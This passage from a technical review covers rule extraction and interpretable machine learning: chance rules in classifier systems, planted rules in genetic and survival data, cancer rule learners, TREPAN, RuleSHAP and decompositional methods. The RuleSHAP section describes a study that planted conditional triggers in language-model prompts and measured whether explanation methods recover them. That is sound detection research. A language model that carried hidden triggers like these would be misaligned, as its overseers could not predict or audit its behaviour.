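One defence is to search less. The biomedical system ExSTraCS 2.0 caps the number of conditions in a rule at a level that depends on the training data. In the example, a cap of two would remove all but 11 of the chance rules, but it would also exclude any true three-way interaction. Raising the cap to three would bring back 8,100 chance rules. Requiring each rule to cover a minimum number of cases works better in this example. With a minimum of ten, only about one perfect chance rule remains across all the lengths in the table, but the search can no longer find a true rule about a small subgroup.

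Another defence is to change how the system scores rules. Urbanowicz, Olson and Moore (2016), in *Pareto inspired multi-objective rule fitness for noise-adaptive rule-based machine learning*, proposed scoring them on accuracy and coverage together, without deciding beforehand how much each should count. The method plots every rule as a point, with accuracy on one axis and useful coverage on the other. Useful coverage is the number of cases the rule gets right beyond what chance would give. The Pareto front consists of the rules that no other rule beats on one measure without losing on the other. A rule's fitness is its distance from the origin divided by the distance to the front:

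fitness = ‖(accuracy, coverage / maximum coverage)‖ / ‖corresponding point on the front‖

A rule that is perfect on four cases can still score well under this formula. But a rule that is correct in about 80% of 40 cases can now score just as well, so rules that fit by chance no longer displace it. Urbanowicz and colleagues reported mixed results across several performance measures, though the rule sets became easier to interpret.

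Expert-knowledge weights steer the search towards promising attributes. Despite the name, the weights usually come from an algorithm, not a physician. Relief algorithms compare similar cases and raise an attribute's weight when its value differs between two cases with different outcomes. They can therefore detect some attributes that matter only in combination. In 2012 Urbanowicz, Granizo-Mackenzie and Moore used such weights to guide covering and mutation in an LCS, and it learned more efficiently.

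These measures reduce the number of chance rules, but a researcher still has to check whether the finished model has learned anything, usually by testing it on cases held back from training. On the coin-flip data, a whole rule set would score about 50% on new cases, no better than guessing. Testing individual rules is less reliable. Of the 8,100 perfect rules with three conditions, about 1,060 would be perfect again on 100 new cases, because each rule covers so few of them.

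The researcher must also keep the held-back cases out of every step before testing. If the expert-knowledge weights come from the full dataset, for example, the labels of those cases have already influenced the search.

A permutation test measures how well the same search does when there is no real pattern to find. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the cases, repeats the training, and does this many times. The real result counts as evidence only if it beats nearly all the shuffled ones. The test is slow because 100 shuffles require 100 more training runs. Rudd, Moore and Urbanowicz noted in 2013 that permutation methods for learning classifier systems had appeared only the year before.

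### Planted rules in simulated genetic data

To test whether a method recovers true rules, researchers plant rules in artificial data. Lehr, Yuan and colleagues did this with 42 simulated datasets in *Rule based classifier for the analysis of gene-gene and gene-environment interactions* (2011). The attributes were SNPs, positions in the genome where people differ, and each had the value AA, AB or BB. The datasets had 500, 1,500 or 3,000 SNPs and 300 or 600 patients. In 36 of them, a planted model determined who was ill, with error rates of 5%, 10% or 20%. The other six had random labels.

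Model A used four rules about two SNPs, which together make a patient ill if exactly one of the two SNPs has the value AB. Model B used two rules:

- IF rs5 = BB AND rs10 = AA THEN ill
- IF rs15 = AA AND drug exposure > 105 THEN ill

Lehr and colleagues tested three standard rule learners. RIPPER grows a rule one condition at a time and then prunes it. RIDOR starts with a default such as "everyone is healthy" and adds exceptions, then exceptions to the exceptions. PART builds decision trees and turns their best branches into rules. They tried 18 settings for RIPPER, 9 for RIDOR and 30 for PART, and trained 2,394 models in total. For each planted model, the table shows how many of the 18 datasets had at least one successful setting.

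| | RIPPER | RIDOR | PART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole of model A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole of model B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| At least one rule of model A | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| At least one rule of model B | 18 | 17 | 14 |

Success in "at least one setting" is a lenient standard, because someone with real data would not know which of the 18 RIPPER models was the right one. Across all runs, RIPPER recovered model A exactly in 26 of 324 attempts (8%) and model B in 134 of 324 (41%). Model A may be harder partly because RIPPER adds conditions one at a time, and either SNP alone can be a poor predictor of illness.

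RIPPER never recovered all of model A from 300 patients, but it did so in six of nine datasets with 600. With 20% noise, it never recovered all of model B, but it found at least one of the model's two rules in all six of those datasets. A rule set from noisy data can therefore contain a true rule alongside false ones.

RIPPER still produced models on the datasets with random labels, with a median of six rules and 15 attributes. Every rule learned from random labels is a false positive in the usual sense. Lehr and colleagues report no false positives on these datasets, but they counted one only if a method found the rules of model A or B. Those are a few specific rules among millions, so a method would hardly ever find them in random data.

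They also noticed that models trained on random labels used about twice as many attributes as the others, and suggested treating a high attribute count as a warning sign. This would be weak evidence about a single model, because RIPPER's median on random labels was 15 attributes, while some of its models for the real pattern in model A used 28 or more.

In 2015, Urbanowicz and Moore tested ExSTraCS 2.0 on a harder version of the task, using noisy simulated genetic datasets with 20, 200 and 2,000 attributes. They reported that limiting the number of conditions per rule and improving the expert-knowledge weights raised nearly every performance measure at 20 attributes, and that the system could then handle 200 and 2,000.

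### Predicting survival times

Survival-LCS extends ExSTraCS to data in which the outcome is a length of time, such as how long a patient lives after diagnosis. Such data are usually censored, meaning that some patients leave the study or outlive it, so researchers don't observe when they die.

Each rule predicts an interval for the time of death. If that time is known, the rule is correct when its interval contains it, and the rule's error grows with the distance between that time and the middle of the interval. If the patient left the study at time 12, a rule that predicts 14 to 20 could still be right, so it joins the correct set with an error of zero. For a rule that predicts 10 to 16, two of the six time units have passed without a death, so its error is 2/6, or about 0.33.

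Woodward and colleagues tested the system on 288 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each, with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 attributes and 10%, 40% or 80% of patients censored. On the datasets with 100 attributes, they compared it with Cox regression, the standard method, which assumes that each attribute multiplies a patient's risk by a factor that stays the same over time. They measured prediction error with the integrated Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of survival and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

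The results depended on the planted pattern and on the censoring. This table counts the comparisons in which Survival-LCS had the lower error. It omits the Weibull, one of the four survival-time distributions, because many of its scores were invalid.

| Patients censored | Effects that add up | Effects that interact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 40% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 80% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

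Cox regression is designed for additive effects and, as expected, won 15 of those 18 comparisons. It also won every comparison with 80% censoring, even when the planted effect was an interaction that it cannot represent. At that level, only 200 of the 1,000 patients have a known time of death, which leaves little data for learning rules. Many of the differences were small, and the two methods' confidence intervals mostly overlapped.

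Permutation tests on the same 36 datasets show a similar decline. Survival-LCS did significantly better on unshuffled than on shuffled data in 11 of the 12 datasets with 10% censoring, but in only three of 12 with 40% and two of 12 with 80%.

Survival-LCS could run with 1,000 or 10,000 attributes, while standard Cox regression could not. Woodward and colleagues describe Survival-LCS's scores on these larger datasets as stable except under heavy censoring, since they were mostly below 0.25. But on the smaller datasets with interacting effects and 10% censoring, Cox regression scored between 0.12 and 0.16 even though it could not represent the planted pattern. Without permutation tests, which would have taken too much computing on the larger datasets, a score below 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that Survival-LCS found the pattern. Woodward and colleagues also did not test versions of Cox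 regression that can handle many attributes, or other machine-learning methods.

The rules themselves are better evidence. For one dataset with 100 attributes, two of which interact, Woodward and colleagues list the ten rules with the most copies in the population. Nearly all specify both interacting attributes, and they mostly leave out the other 98. Most of the highest-accuracy rules appeared only after 95,000 training steps, nearly twice as many as the system's first evaluation allowed.

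### Real tumours

Recovering a planted rule shows that a method can find that kind of pattern at that sample size and noise level, but not that a real disease follows such a pattern. Simulations also leave out much of what goes wrong in real data. Lehr and colleagues generated their SNPs independently, but neighbouring SNPs in a real genome are often correlated, so several different rules can fit almost equally well. In the survival simulations, censored patients left the study at exactly the time they would have died.

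With real data, researchers can test predictions but have no list of true rules to compare with. Glaab, Bacardit and colleagues (2012), in *Using Rule-Based Machine Learning for Candidate Disease Gene Prioritization and Sample Classification*, applied two evolutionary rule learners to measurements of gene activity in three cancers:

| Dataset | Samples | Genes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma (two types) | 77 | 7,129 |
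| Prostate (tumour or healthy) | 102 | 12,600 |
| Breast (two types) | 128 | 47,293 |

GAssist is a Pittsburgh system. BioHEL finds one rule with a genetic algorithm, removes the samples it covers, and repeats until the rules cover every sample. Its fitness function rewards accuracy, simplicity and coverage, and the reward for coverage rises more slowly once a rule covers a set share of the samples. In most of the tests, a separate method first selected at most 30 genes. Glaab and colleagues repeated that selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only the training samples. If they had chosen 30 of 47,293 genes using all the samples, some genes would have looked useful only because they happened to match the test labels.

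The models reached accuracies above 90%, competitive with support vector machines, a strong method whose models are harder to read. Always guessing the more common class would be right for 75% of the lymphoma samples, 51% of the prostate samples and 66% of the breast samples. However, Glaab and colleagues ran the learner 100 times and combined the resulting 100 rule sets by vote to make each prediction, so a biologist who reads one rule set sees only a hundredth of the model whose accuracy was reported.

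Glaab and colleagues assessed the genes in the rules by searching the biomedical literature for articles that mention them together with the disease. BioHEL's top genes had stronger links to the disease than those from a conventional selection method. This is some evidence that the rules use relevant genes, but a literature search favours genes that researchers have already studied, and it does not test whether the combinations in the rules are right.

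A rule can also predict well for the wrong reason. Verda, Parodi and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing gene expression data for pediatric and adult cancer diagnosis*, applied a rule learner called the Logic Learning Machine to eight cancer datasets. One contained bone marrow samples from 94 people with multiple myeloma, a milder form of it, or monoclonal gammopathy, a condition that can precede it. The program produced two rules for the gammopathy:

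- IF SNHG3_1 ≤ 9.28 AND SNORA14B ≤ 4.30 THEN monoclonal gammopathy
- IF Control_3389 ≤ 8.20 THEN monoclonal gammopathy

Control_3389 is a reading from artificial DNA that the measuring chip uses as an internal control, so it should carry no information about the disease. Yet the rule based on it correctly covered 12 of the 20 gammopathy samples. Verda and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithm or variability in the measurements was at fault. Differences in how a laboratory handled the groups of samples could also produce a rule like this.

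The problem could not be seen from the accuracy. The classifier labelled 94.7% of the samples correctly in cross-validation, and the rule with the two genes already covered 19 of the 20 gammopathy cases, so at most one depended on the control reading alone. The artefact was found because the rule was readable and included the input's name. If the chip's makers had given the control a name like those of the genes, a reader might well have missed it.

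Permutation tests and held-out samples cannot detect this kind of error. In another of the eight datasets, a single threshold on the gene COQ10A perfectly separated 21 samples of hormone-treated kidney cancer cells from 21 controls. If the labels were random, the chance that at least one of the 33,297 measurements would do this is about one in eight million. The difference is almost certainly real, but the calculation does not show whether it comes from the biology or from how the samples were prepared.

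Verda and colleagues call their accuracies an upper limit because they tuned the methods for accuracy and had no independent patients for a final test. At least one of the researchers worked for Rulex, the company that sells the software.

### Whether the same rules come back

A rule that depends on a few patients may disappear when they are missing from the training data. Cangelosi, Blengio and colleagues (2013), in *Logic Learning Machine creates explicit and stable rules stratifying neuroblastoma patients*, measured this for 182 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The program had only four attributes: tumour stage, age, whether the tumour had extra copies of the gene MYCN, and whether the activity of a set of genes indicated low oxygen in the tumour. The outcome was whether the patient was alive five years later.

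The program produced seven rules from the full dataset. Cangelosi and colleagues then gave each rule a stability score, based on how consistently it reappeared in 50 classifiers from cross-validation. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.94. Four of the rules show how little stability has to do with the other measures (coverage here is the share of patients with the predicted outcome whom the rule covers):

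| Rule | Coverage | Error | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, stage 3 or 4, aged 1 or over → dies | 64% | 3% | 0.94 |
| Extra MYCN, any stage except 2, aged 1 or over → dies | 50% | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| Normal oxygen, normal MYCN → survives | 89% | 23% | 0.64 |
| Extra MYCN, stage 1, 2 or 4s → survives | 1.5% | 0% | 0.80 |

The rule with a stability of 0.50 was almost always right and highly significant in a statistical test. The rule that covers two patients (1.5% of the survivors) had a stability of 0.80 but was not significant. Another of the seven rules appeared only when one particular patient was in the training data. These results came from data with four attributes, far fewer than in a typical genetic study.

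Cangelosi and colleagues then removed the patients who caused the instability and retrained the program, repeating this until every rule had a stability of 1. They removed 28 patients, or 15% of the dataset, and were left with four rules. They had good reason to remove most of these patients, because 24 of them had the same values for all four attributes and about half had survived, so no rule based on those attributes could have separated the survivors from the rest. But removing them makes the final stability scores hard to interpret, since the procedure stops only when the scores are perfect.

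Cangelosi and colleagues tested the four rules on 51 other patients, after removing eight who matched the profiles they had already excluded. The rules were correct for 86% of the remaining 43. Rules without the oxygen attribute scored 82%, and a simplified version of the standard clinical scheme scored 84%, both apparently on all 51 patients. If the eight removed patients count as unanswered, the four rules were correct for 37 of 51, or 73%.

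One of the four rules predicts death for patients aged one or over with stage 4 disease, and another predicts survival for patients with normal oxygen and normal MYCN. A new patient with the same profile as the 24 excluded patients fits both rules, so a physician using them also needs an instruction to make no prediction for such patients.

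## Extracting rules from a network's inputs and outputs

Pedagogical extraction depends on a trained network's ability to classify any example a researcher makes up. Researchers who study a rare cancer cannot find another thousand patients to check a doubtful rule about the disease, but they can easily check a rule about a network by having it classify invented patients. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm is a good example of this approach.

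### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first runs the training cases through the network and replaces their true outcomes with the network's outputs. If a patient needed a bed but the network's output was "send home", the label becomes "send home". It then grows a decision tree from these labels. The tree asks one question at each branching point, or node, and TREPAN always expands the unfinished node with the highest score:

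score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is how often the tree matches the network on those inputs alone. Suppose 40% of patients reach one node, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first.

Ordinary tree learners have less data for choosing each question as the tree gets deeper. Craven and Shavlik had about 270 training patients for one of their tasks, diagnosing heart disease, so three even splits would leave about 34 patients at each node. TREPAN tops up every node to at least 1,000 cases. It generates artificial patients who satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node and uses the network to label them.

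The questions are M-of-N tests, which are passed when at least M of N conditions hold. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the labels, then tries adding others, either keeping the required number the same or raising it by one. From "over 65" it could move to "at least 2 of (over 65, breathless)" and then to "at least 2 of (over 65, breathless, low oxygen)". A tree with one condition per question needs several nodes to express that last test. In one of Craven's later experiments, on recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), a tree with a single M-of-N question had higher fidelity than much larger trees with one condition per question.

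A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same label. The user also limits the total number of questions, which Craven and Shavlik set to 15. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
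|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was significant on all but the promoter task. Extracting a tree from a network can therefore be worthwhile even when the original data are available, at least for tasks where the network is the better learner. TREPAN's trees are less compact than their number of questions suggests, because an M-of-N question can list many conditions. The average promoter tree lists 23.8 conditions, against 11.2 for C4.5. TREPAN's tree was much shorter by this count only on protein-coding DNA, with 36 conditions against 155.

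### Which inputs to query

Using the network to label new inputs eliminates most rules that fit by chance. Suppose a rule matches the network's output on four patients, but the network predicts admission for half of all patients who meet the rule's conditions. The probability that 20 more such patients would all get the label the rule predicts is about one in a million. However, a rule that passes this test describes only the network. If the network learned a chance pattern from its training data, the queries will confirm that pattern every time.

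The promoter task has 57 positions with four possible bases at each, which makes about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs, too many to query. Craven writes that sampling them uniformly is reasonable for someone who wants an equally faithful description everywhere. But a short tree often can't be faithful everywhere, so TREPAN concentrates on inputs like those that occur in practice. It draws each value at roughly its frequency in the training data.

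This method draws each value independently, so it can generate impossible cases. If 10% of a hospital's patients are infants and 5% are pregnant, one made-up patient in 200 will be a pregnant infant. The network labels these cases too, and the tree may waste a question on them. To reduce the problem, TREPAN recalculates the frequencies at a node if the training cases there differ significantly from those higher up. On the "yes" branch of the question "pregnant?", for instance, it would then generate no infants.

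Craven tested these choices on six tasks by changing one part of the algorithm at a time. Uniform sampling made fidelity considerably worse on three tasks. Leaving out the artificial cases altogether also made it worse on three. On a task with telephone data, however, fidelity was considerably better without them. Craven argues that the artificial cases were misleading there because many of the task's inputs depend on one another. Recalculating the frequencies made almost no difference on any task.

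Unlabelled real cases, where they exist, avoid this problem because the network can label them. Craven suggests using recordings from a robot's sensors and DNA sequences that biologists have not yet characterised.

### RuleSHAP

A language model's inputs are texts, and a rule about individual words would seldom be useful. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) looked instead for rules such as "if a topic is uncommon and positive, the model writes a longer explanation". Five language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B, each explained between 4,179 and 10,544 topics about climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, including how common, positive and controversial they were. Software measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the explanations, and a language model scored three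 other qualities. The rules connect the topic ratings to these measurements and scores.

Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, first estimates how much each rating matters. It uses SHAP, which scores an input by the average change in the output when that input is added to different combinations of the others. SHAP normally requires running the model on altered inputs. But a prompt's topic can't be made one point less common without changing it in other ways, so RuleSHAP uses the most similar real topic instead. This step needs no new queries, whereas TREPAN does need them. RuleSHAP summarises the scores as one weight per rating, and the weights add up to 1.

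Next, it builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. At each level a tree considers roughly one rating, and ratings with higher weights get priority. Every path through a tree becomes a candidate rule. RuleSHAP then fits a weighted sum of the candidates to the measured output by minimising

½ Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ(uᵢ))² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

Here vᵢ is the measurement for topic i, such as the length of the explanation, and rⱼ(uᵢ) is 1 if the topic's ratings uᵢ meet the conditions of rule j and 0 otherwise. The second sum is a penalty that pushes most rule weights wⱼ to zero, and the constant α sets its strength. The penalty is smaller for rules with a high ρⱼ, the average SHAP weight of the ratings in the rule. A rule with a ρⱼ of 0.4 gets about a quarter of the penalty of a rule with 0.1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The rules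 with the largest weights come first in the final list.

Sovrano tested the method by planting triggers. A program checked each topic's ratings and added an instruction to the prompt if the ratings met a condition. For example, it requested several paragraphs if the topic scored at most 2 for commonality and at least 3 for positivity. Each of the five models had 14 pairs of a condition and an affected measurement, for a total of 70. The table shows how often the top-ranked rule had exactly the planted conditions. RuleFit is the older method that RuleSHAP extends with SHAP weights.

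| Type of trigger | Planted | Found by RuleSHAP | Found by RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Conditions joined by AND | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| Also involving separated values (a rating of 1, 3 or 5) | 30 | 12 | 8 |

RuleSHAP found 40 of the 70 and RuleFit 22, while a single decision tree found none. Sovrano also checked whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted trigger, whatever conditions it used. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. RuleSHAP and RuleFit scored almost the same, with medians of 0.76 and 0.75. RuleFit's rules often picked out nearly the right topics with the wrong conditions. Such rules would be good enough to predict which explanations will be long, but not to reconstruct the planted instruction.

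The test favoured both methods, because the planted conditions used the same 11 ratings they received as inputs. A language model's real habits may depend on something that none of these ratings measures. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model over all the tests, so people would read only the top of each list.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on models without planted triggers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effects in the leading rules had the same direction on new topics 97% of the time. One rule linked dense, uncommon and negative topics to more subjective explanations. Telling the model to be objective on the 173 topics that met this rule cut their average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. This drop is weak evidence that the rule is right, since the same instruction would probably lower scores on other topics too.

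### Learning classifier systems as surrogates

An LCS could also serve as a surrogate. If a researcher trained it on the network's labels instead of the true ones, each rule's accuracy would be its fidelity to the network on the cases that rule covers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list several pedagogical methods that already use genetic search to find rules about networks, including G-REX.

Even so, few studies seem to have trained an LCS on a network's outputs. Researchers usually train the LCS directly on the data and present it as an alternative to a network. For example, *RASF-LCS* (Zahvie, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) trained an LCS on two sets of loan applications. On the first set, it was 86.5% accurate, compared with 88.9% for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and 78% for rejecting every application. The system produced about 6,500 rules, most with one to three conditions.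 A surrogate with that many rules would be about as hard to understand as the network it was meant to explain. Compaction could reduce the number of rules, but it is an open question how much fidelity would remain.

Some researchers have put neural networks inside rules instead of extracting rules from networks. The review *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) describes X-NCS, in which a small neural network replaces the condition and action of each rule. As the review points out, this gives up the main advantage of a rule-based system, which is that people can read it.

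### How fidelity can mislead

The chapter *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* calls fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation, because an explanation that gets the network's outputs wrong cannot be valid. High fidelity is therefore necessary, but it does not by itself show that an explanation is valid.

The accuracy of the rules can differ from the network's by as much as 1 minus the fidelity, so fidelity alone does not determine how accurate the rules are. If a network is 90% accurate and its rules have 92% fidelity, the rules could be anywhere from 82% to 98% accurate.

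When both accuracies are known, it is possible to work out how many of the network's mistakes the rules repeat. Let a be the share of cases where only the network is right and b the share where only the rules are right. In a task with two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so

a + b = 1 − fidelity

a − b = accuracy of network − accuracy of rules

Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease trees disagreed with the network on 5.9% of patients, and their error rate was 2.7 percentage points higher. With only two classes, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, so the network was wrong and the tree right on 1.6% of patients. The network was wrong on 15.5% in total, so the tree made the same mistake on 13.9%, or about nine in ten of the network's errors. For the promoter data, the same calculation gives four in ten. Someone who studied the promoter tree to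 find out where the network goes wrong would miss most of its errors, even though the tree agrees with the network on 86% of cases.

Rare outputs are a worse problem. If a network flags 1% of cases as fraud, the rule "never flag" has a fidelity of 99%, compared with 98% for flagging a random 1% of cases. TREPAN can make this mistake too, because it turns a node into a leaf once 95% of the inputs there share a label. If the network flags 1% of the inputs at a node, the leaf will flag none. Reporting fidelity separately for the flagged cases helps, because "never flag" scores zero on them. But the sample has to include those cases. If a behaviour occurs on one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random queries have a 37% chance of missing it completely.

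Fidelity can also make a surrogate look worse than it is, since it counts every disagreement equally. Craven extracted a tree from a network that controlled lifts. The network had 47 inputs and estimated the value of stopping and of continuing. The tree had only four questions and matched about 89% of the network's decisions. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network's two estimates were nearly equal, so either choice would have been acceptable. Craven suggests adding a third label, "either", for such cases. Some later methods fit the tree to the network's probabilities instead of its final answers, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues.

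### Same behaviour, different mechanism

A surrogate can match a network on every sampled input and still compute something different. Suppose a network uses oxygen levels to decide which patients a hospital should admit, and in the hospital's records the breathless patients are exactly those with low oxygen. A rule extracted from these records could use breathlessness instead and still have a fidelity of 100%. If ambulance crews then start giving patients oxygen, some will arrive breathless but with normal readings, and the rule will wrongly predict that the network will admit them. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) criticizes such surrogates in general for not being grounded in the model's internal workings. Its method, MechaRule, starts from RuleSHAP's rules and looks for the neurons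 behind them.

Artificial cases would have exposed the problem in the hospital. TREPAN samples breathlessness and oxygen separately, so some of its artificial patients would be breathless with normal oxygen, and the network's labels for them would show which input it uses. Unrealistic cases like these lowered fidelity on the telephone task. Leaving them out may produce a tree that fits today's patients better, but it gives the researcher less warning of what happens when the patients change.

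A surrogate can remain faithful to its network when conditions change. Craven extracted the lift tree from a simulation in which all the traffic went down. Its fidelity was 90.8% when some of the traffic also went up and 91.9% when there was twice as much upward traffic, slightly better than under the original conditions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one tree extracted from one network.

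An extracted rule and a network could agree on every possible input and still work in different ways. In Sovrano's experiments, a separate program checked the planted conditions, and the language model only followed the added instruction. A correct rule therefore describes the program and the model together, and does not show which of them contains the condition. Sovrano states that the aim is to find what triggers a behaviour, not the mechanism in the weights.

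An extracted rule may be enough for an audit. A regulator who suspects that a bank's network rejects everyone with a past default can test the rule on real and made-up applications without knowing which neurons are responsible. Someone who wants to predict next year's rejections doesn't need to know this either, provided that next year's applicants resemble those in the sample. The rule seems sufficient for both purposes as long as its fidelity is high for the people in question and not just on average. It does not help an engineer who wants to remove the condition from the network, because queries alone cannot locate the weights that produce it.

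## Extracting rules from weights and hidden activations

Decompositional methods derive rules for a network's neurons to find which part of the network computes a condition. But a single neuron can need hundreds of rules even when its behaviour is simple.

### One neuron, 252 rules

Suppose a neuron has ten on-off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −4.5. With four inputs on, the total is −0.5 and the neuron stays off. With five on, the total is 0.5 and it fires.

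Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) described the simplest way to turn such a neuron into rules, which they called SUBSET. It goes through the combinations of inputs and keeps those that make the neuron fire whatever the remaining inputs are. The ten-input neuron has 252 such combinations with no unnecessary inputs, one for each way to choose five inputs out of ten.

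Each of the 252 rules is necessary, because when only its five inputs are on, every other rule is missing at least one input. A better search could not shorten the list, but a single M-of-N rule, "the neuron fires if at least 5 of the 10 inputs are on", can replace it. With 20 inputs and a threshold of 10, the M-of-N rule is just as short, while the list grows to 184,756 rules.

The search also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have about a million. A neuron connected to all 57 positions of the promoter data would have about 7 × 10³⁹ combinations, if a rule can ignore a position or require one of the four bases there. Shortcuts make SUBSET feasible but somewhat less accurate, and Towell and Shavlik found that its rules tended to be repetitive and hard to interpret.

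### Grouping similar weights

The ten-input neuron is easy to summarise because its weights are equal. Training rarely produces equal weights, so Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method makes them equal first. Their example is a neuron Z with seven inputs, A to G. Three of the weights are near 6 and four are near 1, and Z fires when the sum exceeds 10.9. The method has six steps:

1. Group similar weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. Here A, C and F form one group, and B, D, E and G form the other.
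2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop the groups that never affect whether the neuron fires. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too little. Two heavy inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough without any help. The light inputs therefore make no difference.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases to make up for these changes.
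5. Write one rule per neuron. Z fires if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are on) is greater than 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule where possible: IF at least 2 of (A, C, F) THEN Z.

In the third step, which is usually less clear-cut, the method checks the training cases and drops any group that none of them needs for a correct classification. A rule simplified this way may fail on inputs unlike the training cases.

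The method also assumes that every neuron is nearly always fully on or fully off, and that training does not change what each neuron stands for. Towell and Shavlik used networks that roughly met both assumptions. Their KBANN algorithm builds a network from rules supplied by experts, with a neuron for each intermediate conclusion, and training then adjusts the weights. For the promoter task, biologists' rules described patterns at two places in the DNA, "minus-35" and "minus-10", so the network had neurons for both before training.

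Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters and on splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. On new cases, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks, while the SUBSET rules were significantly less accurate on both tasks. The promoter rules were also far easier to read than the network's 3,000 connections. But four of the eight rules for the two DNA patterns were weighted sums, because more than one group of weights mattered.

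The method is limited to networks built from rules. Towell and Shavlik note that randomly configured networks violate its assumptions, and most networks start from random weights.

### Joining the layers

A physician can make little use of rules about hidden neurons until a method rewrites them in terms of the inputs. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended this approach from one hidden layer to several.

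DeepRED works backwards from the output. It records every neuron's activation on the training cases and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. One path through the tree might be:

- IF neuron 1 > 0.5 AND neuron 2 ≤ 0.3 THEN admit

DeepRED then fits another tree to predict, from the layer below, whether "neuron 1 > 0.5" holds. It does the same for "neuron 2 ≤ 0.3" and continues until every condition refers to an input.

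Each substitution multiplies the number of rules, because it produces an AND of ORs that the method has to expand into an OR of ANDs. Suppose a rule requires both "neuron 1 > 0.5" and "neuron 2 ≤ 0.3", and that three paths lead to the first condition and four to the second. Any pair of these paths can occur together, so the rule becomes 12 rules. If every path has two conditions, each of the 12 rules has four. If each of those conditions has three paths in the next layer down, each rule becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 12 × 81 = 972. Some of these will contradict themselves or repeat others, but the growth is still exponential. To limit the work, DeepRED can prune less important parts of the network first, as Hailesilassie describes.

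A method can avoid this multiplication by keeping each layer's rules separate. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) fits rules between neighbouring layers and writes them as a logic program, in which the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another. The program stays smaller, but a reader has to trace conditions such as "the first neuron in layer 2 is at most −0.37" back to the inputs.

Errors accumulate either way. In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) warns that mistakes in one layer's rules carry over into the next and can sharply reduce overall fidelity. If the rules for each of five layers were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, only 77% of cases would have no errors in any layer.

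### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ECLAIRE, which avoids both the multiplication and the long chain of approximations. It handles each hidden layer separately and uses it to predict the network's output directly. For the layer with neurons 1 and 2, it might find the same rule as DeepRED:

- IF neuron 1 > 0.5 AND neuron 2 ≤ 0.3 THEN admit

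ECLAIRE treats this rule as a whole. It labels each training case by whether both conditions hold, then fits a single tree that predicts this label from the inputs. If five paths in the tree lead to "yes", they become five rules for admission. Another rule whose tree has six such paths adds six more, so the counts add up instead of multiplying. ECLAIRE repeats this for every hidden layer, pools all the rules, and predicts by majority vote.

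When ECLAIRE uses C5.0, a standard tree-learning program, its running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training cases and m the size of the largest layer. Doubling the number of training cases can therefore multiply the time by eight. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues believe ECLAIRE was the first decompositional method to handle arbitrary deep networks without exponential running time.

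They compared it with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0 and with REM-D, an optimised form of DeepRED. PedC5.0 is a pedagogical baseline that fits C5.0 to the network's outputs, while plain C5.0 learns from the true labels.

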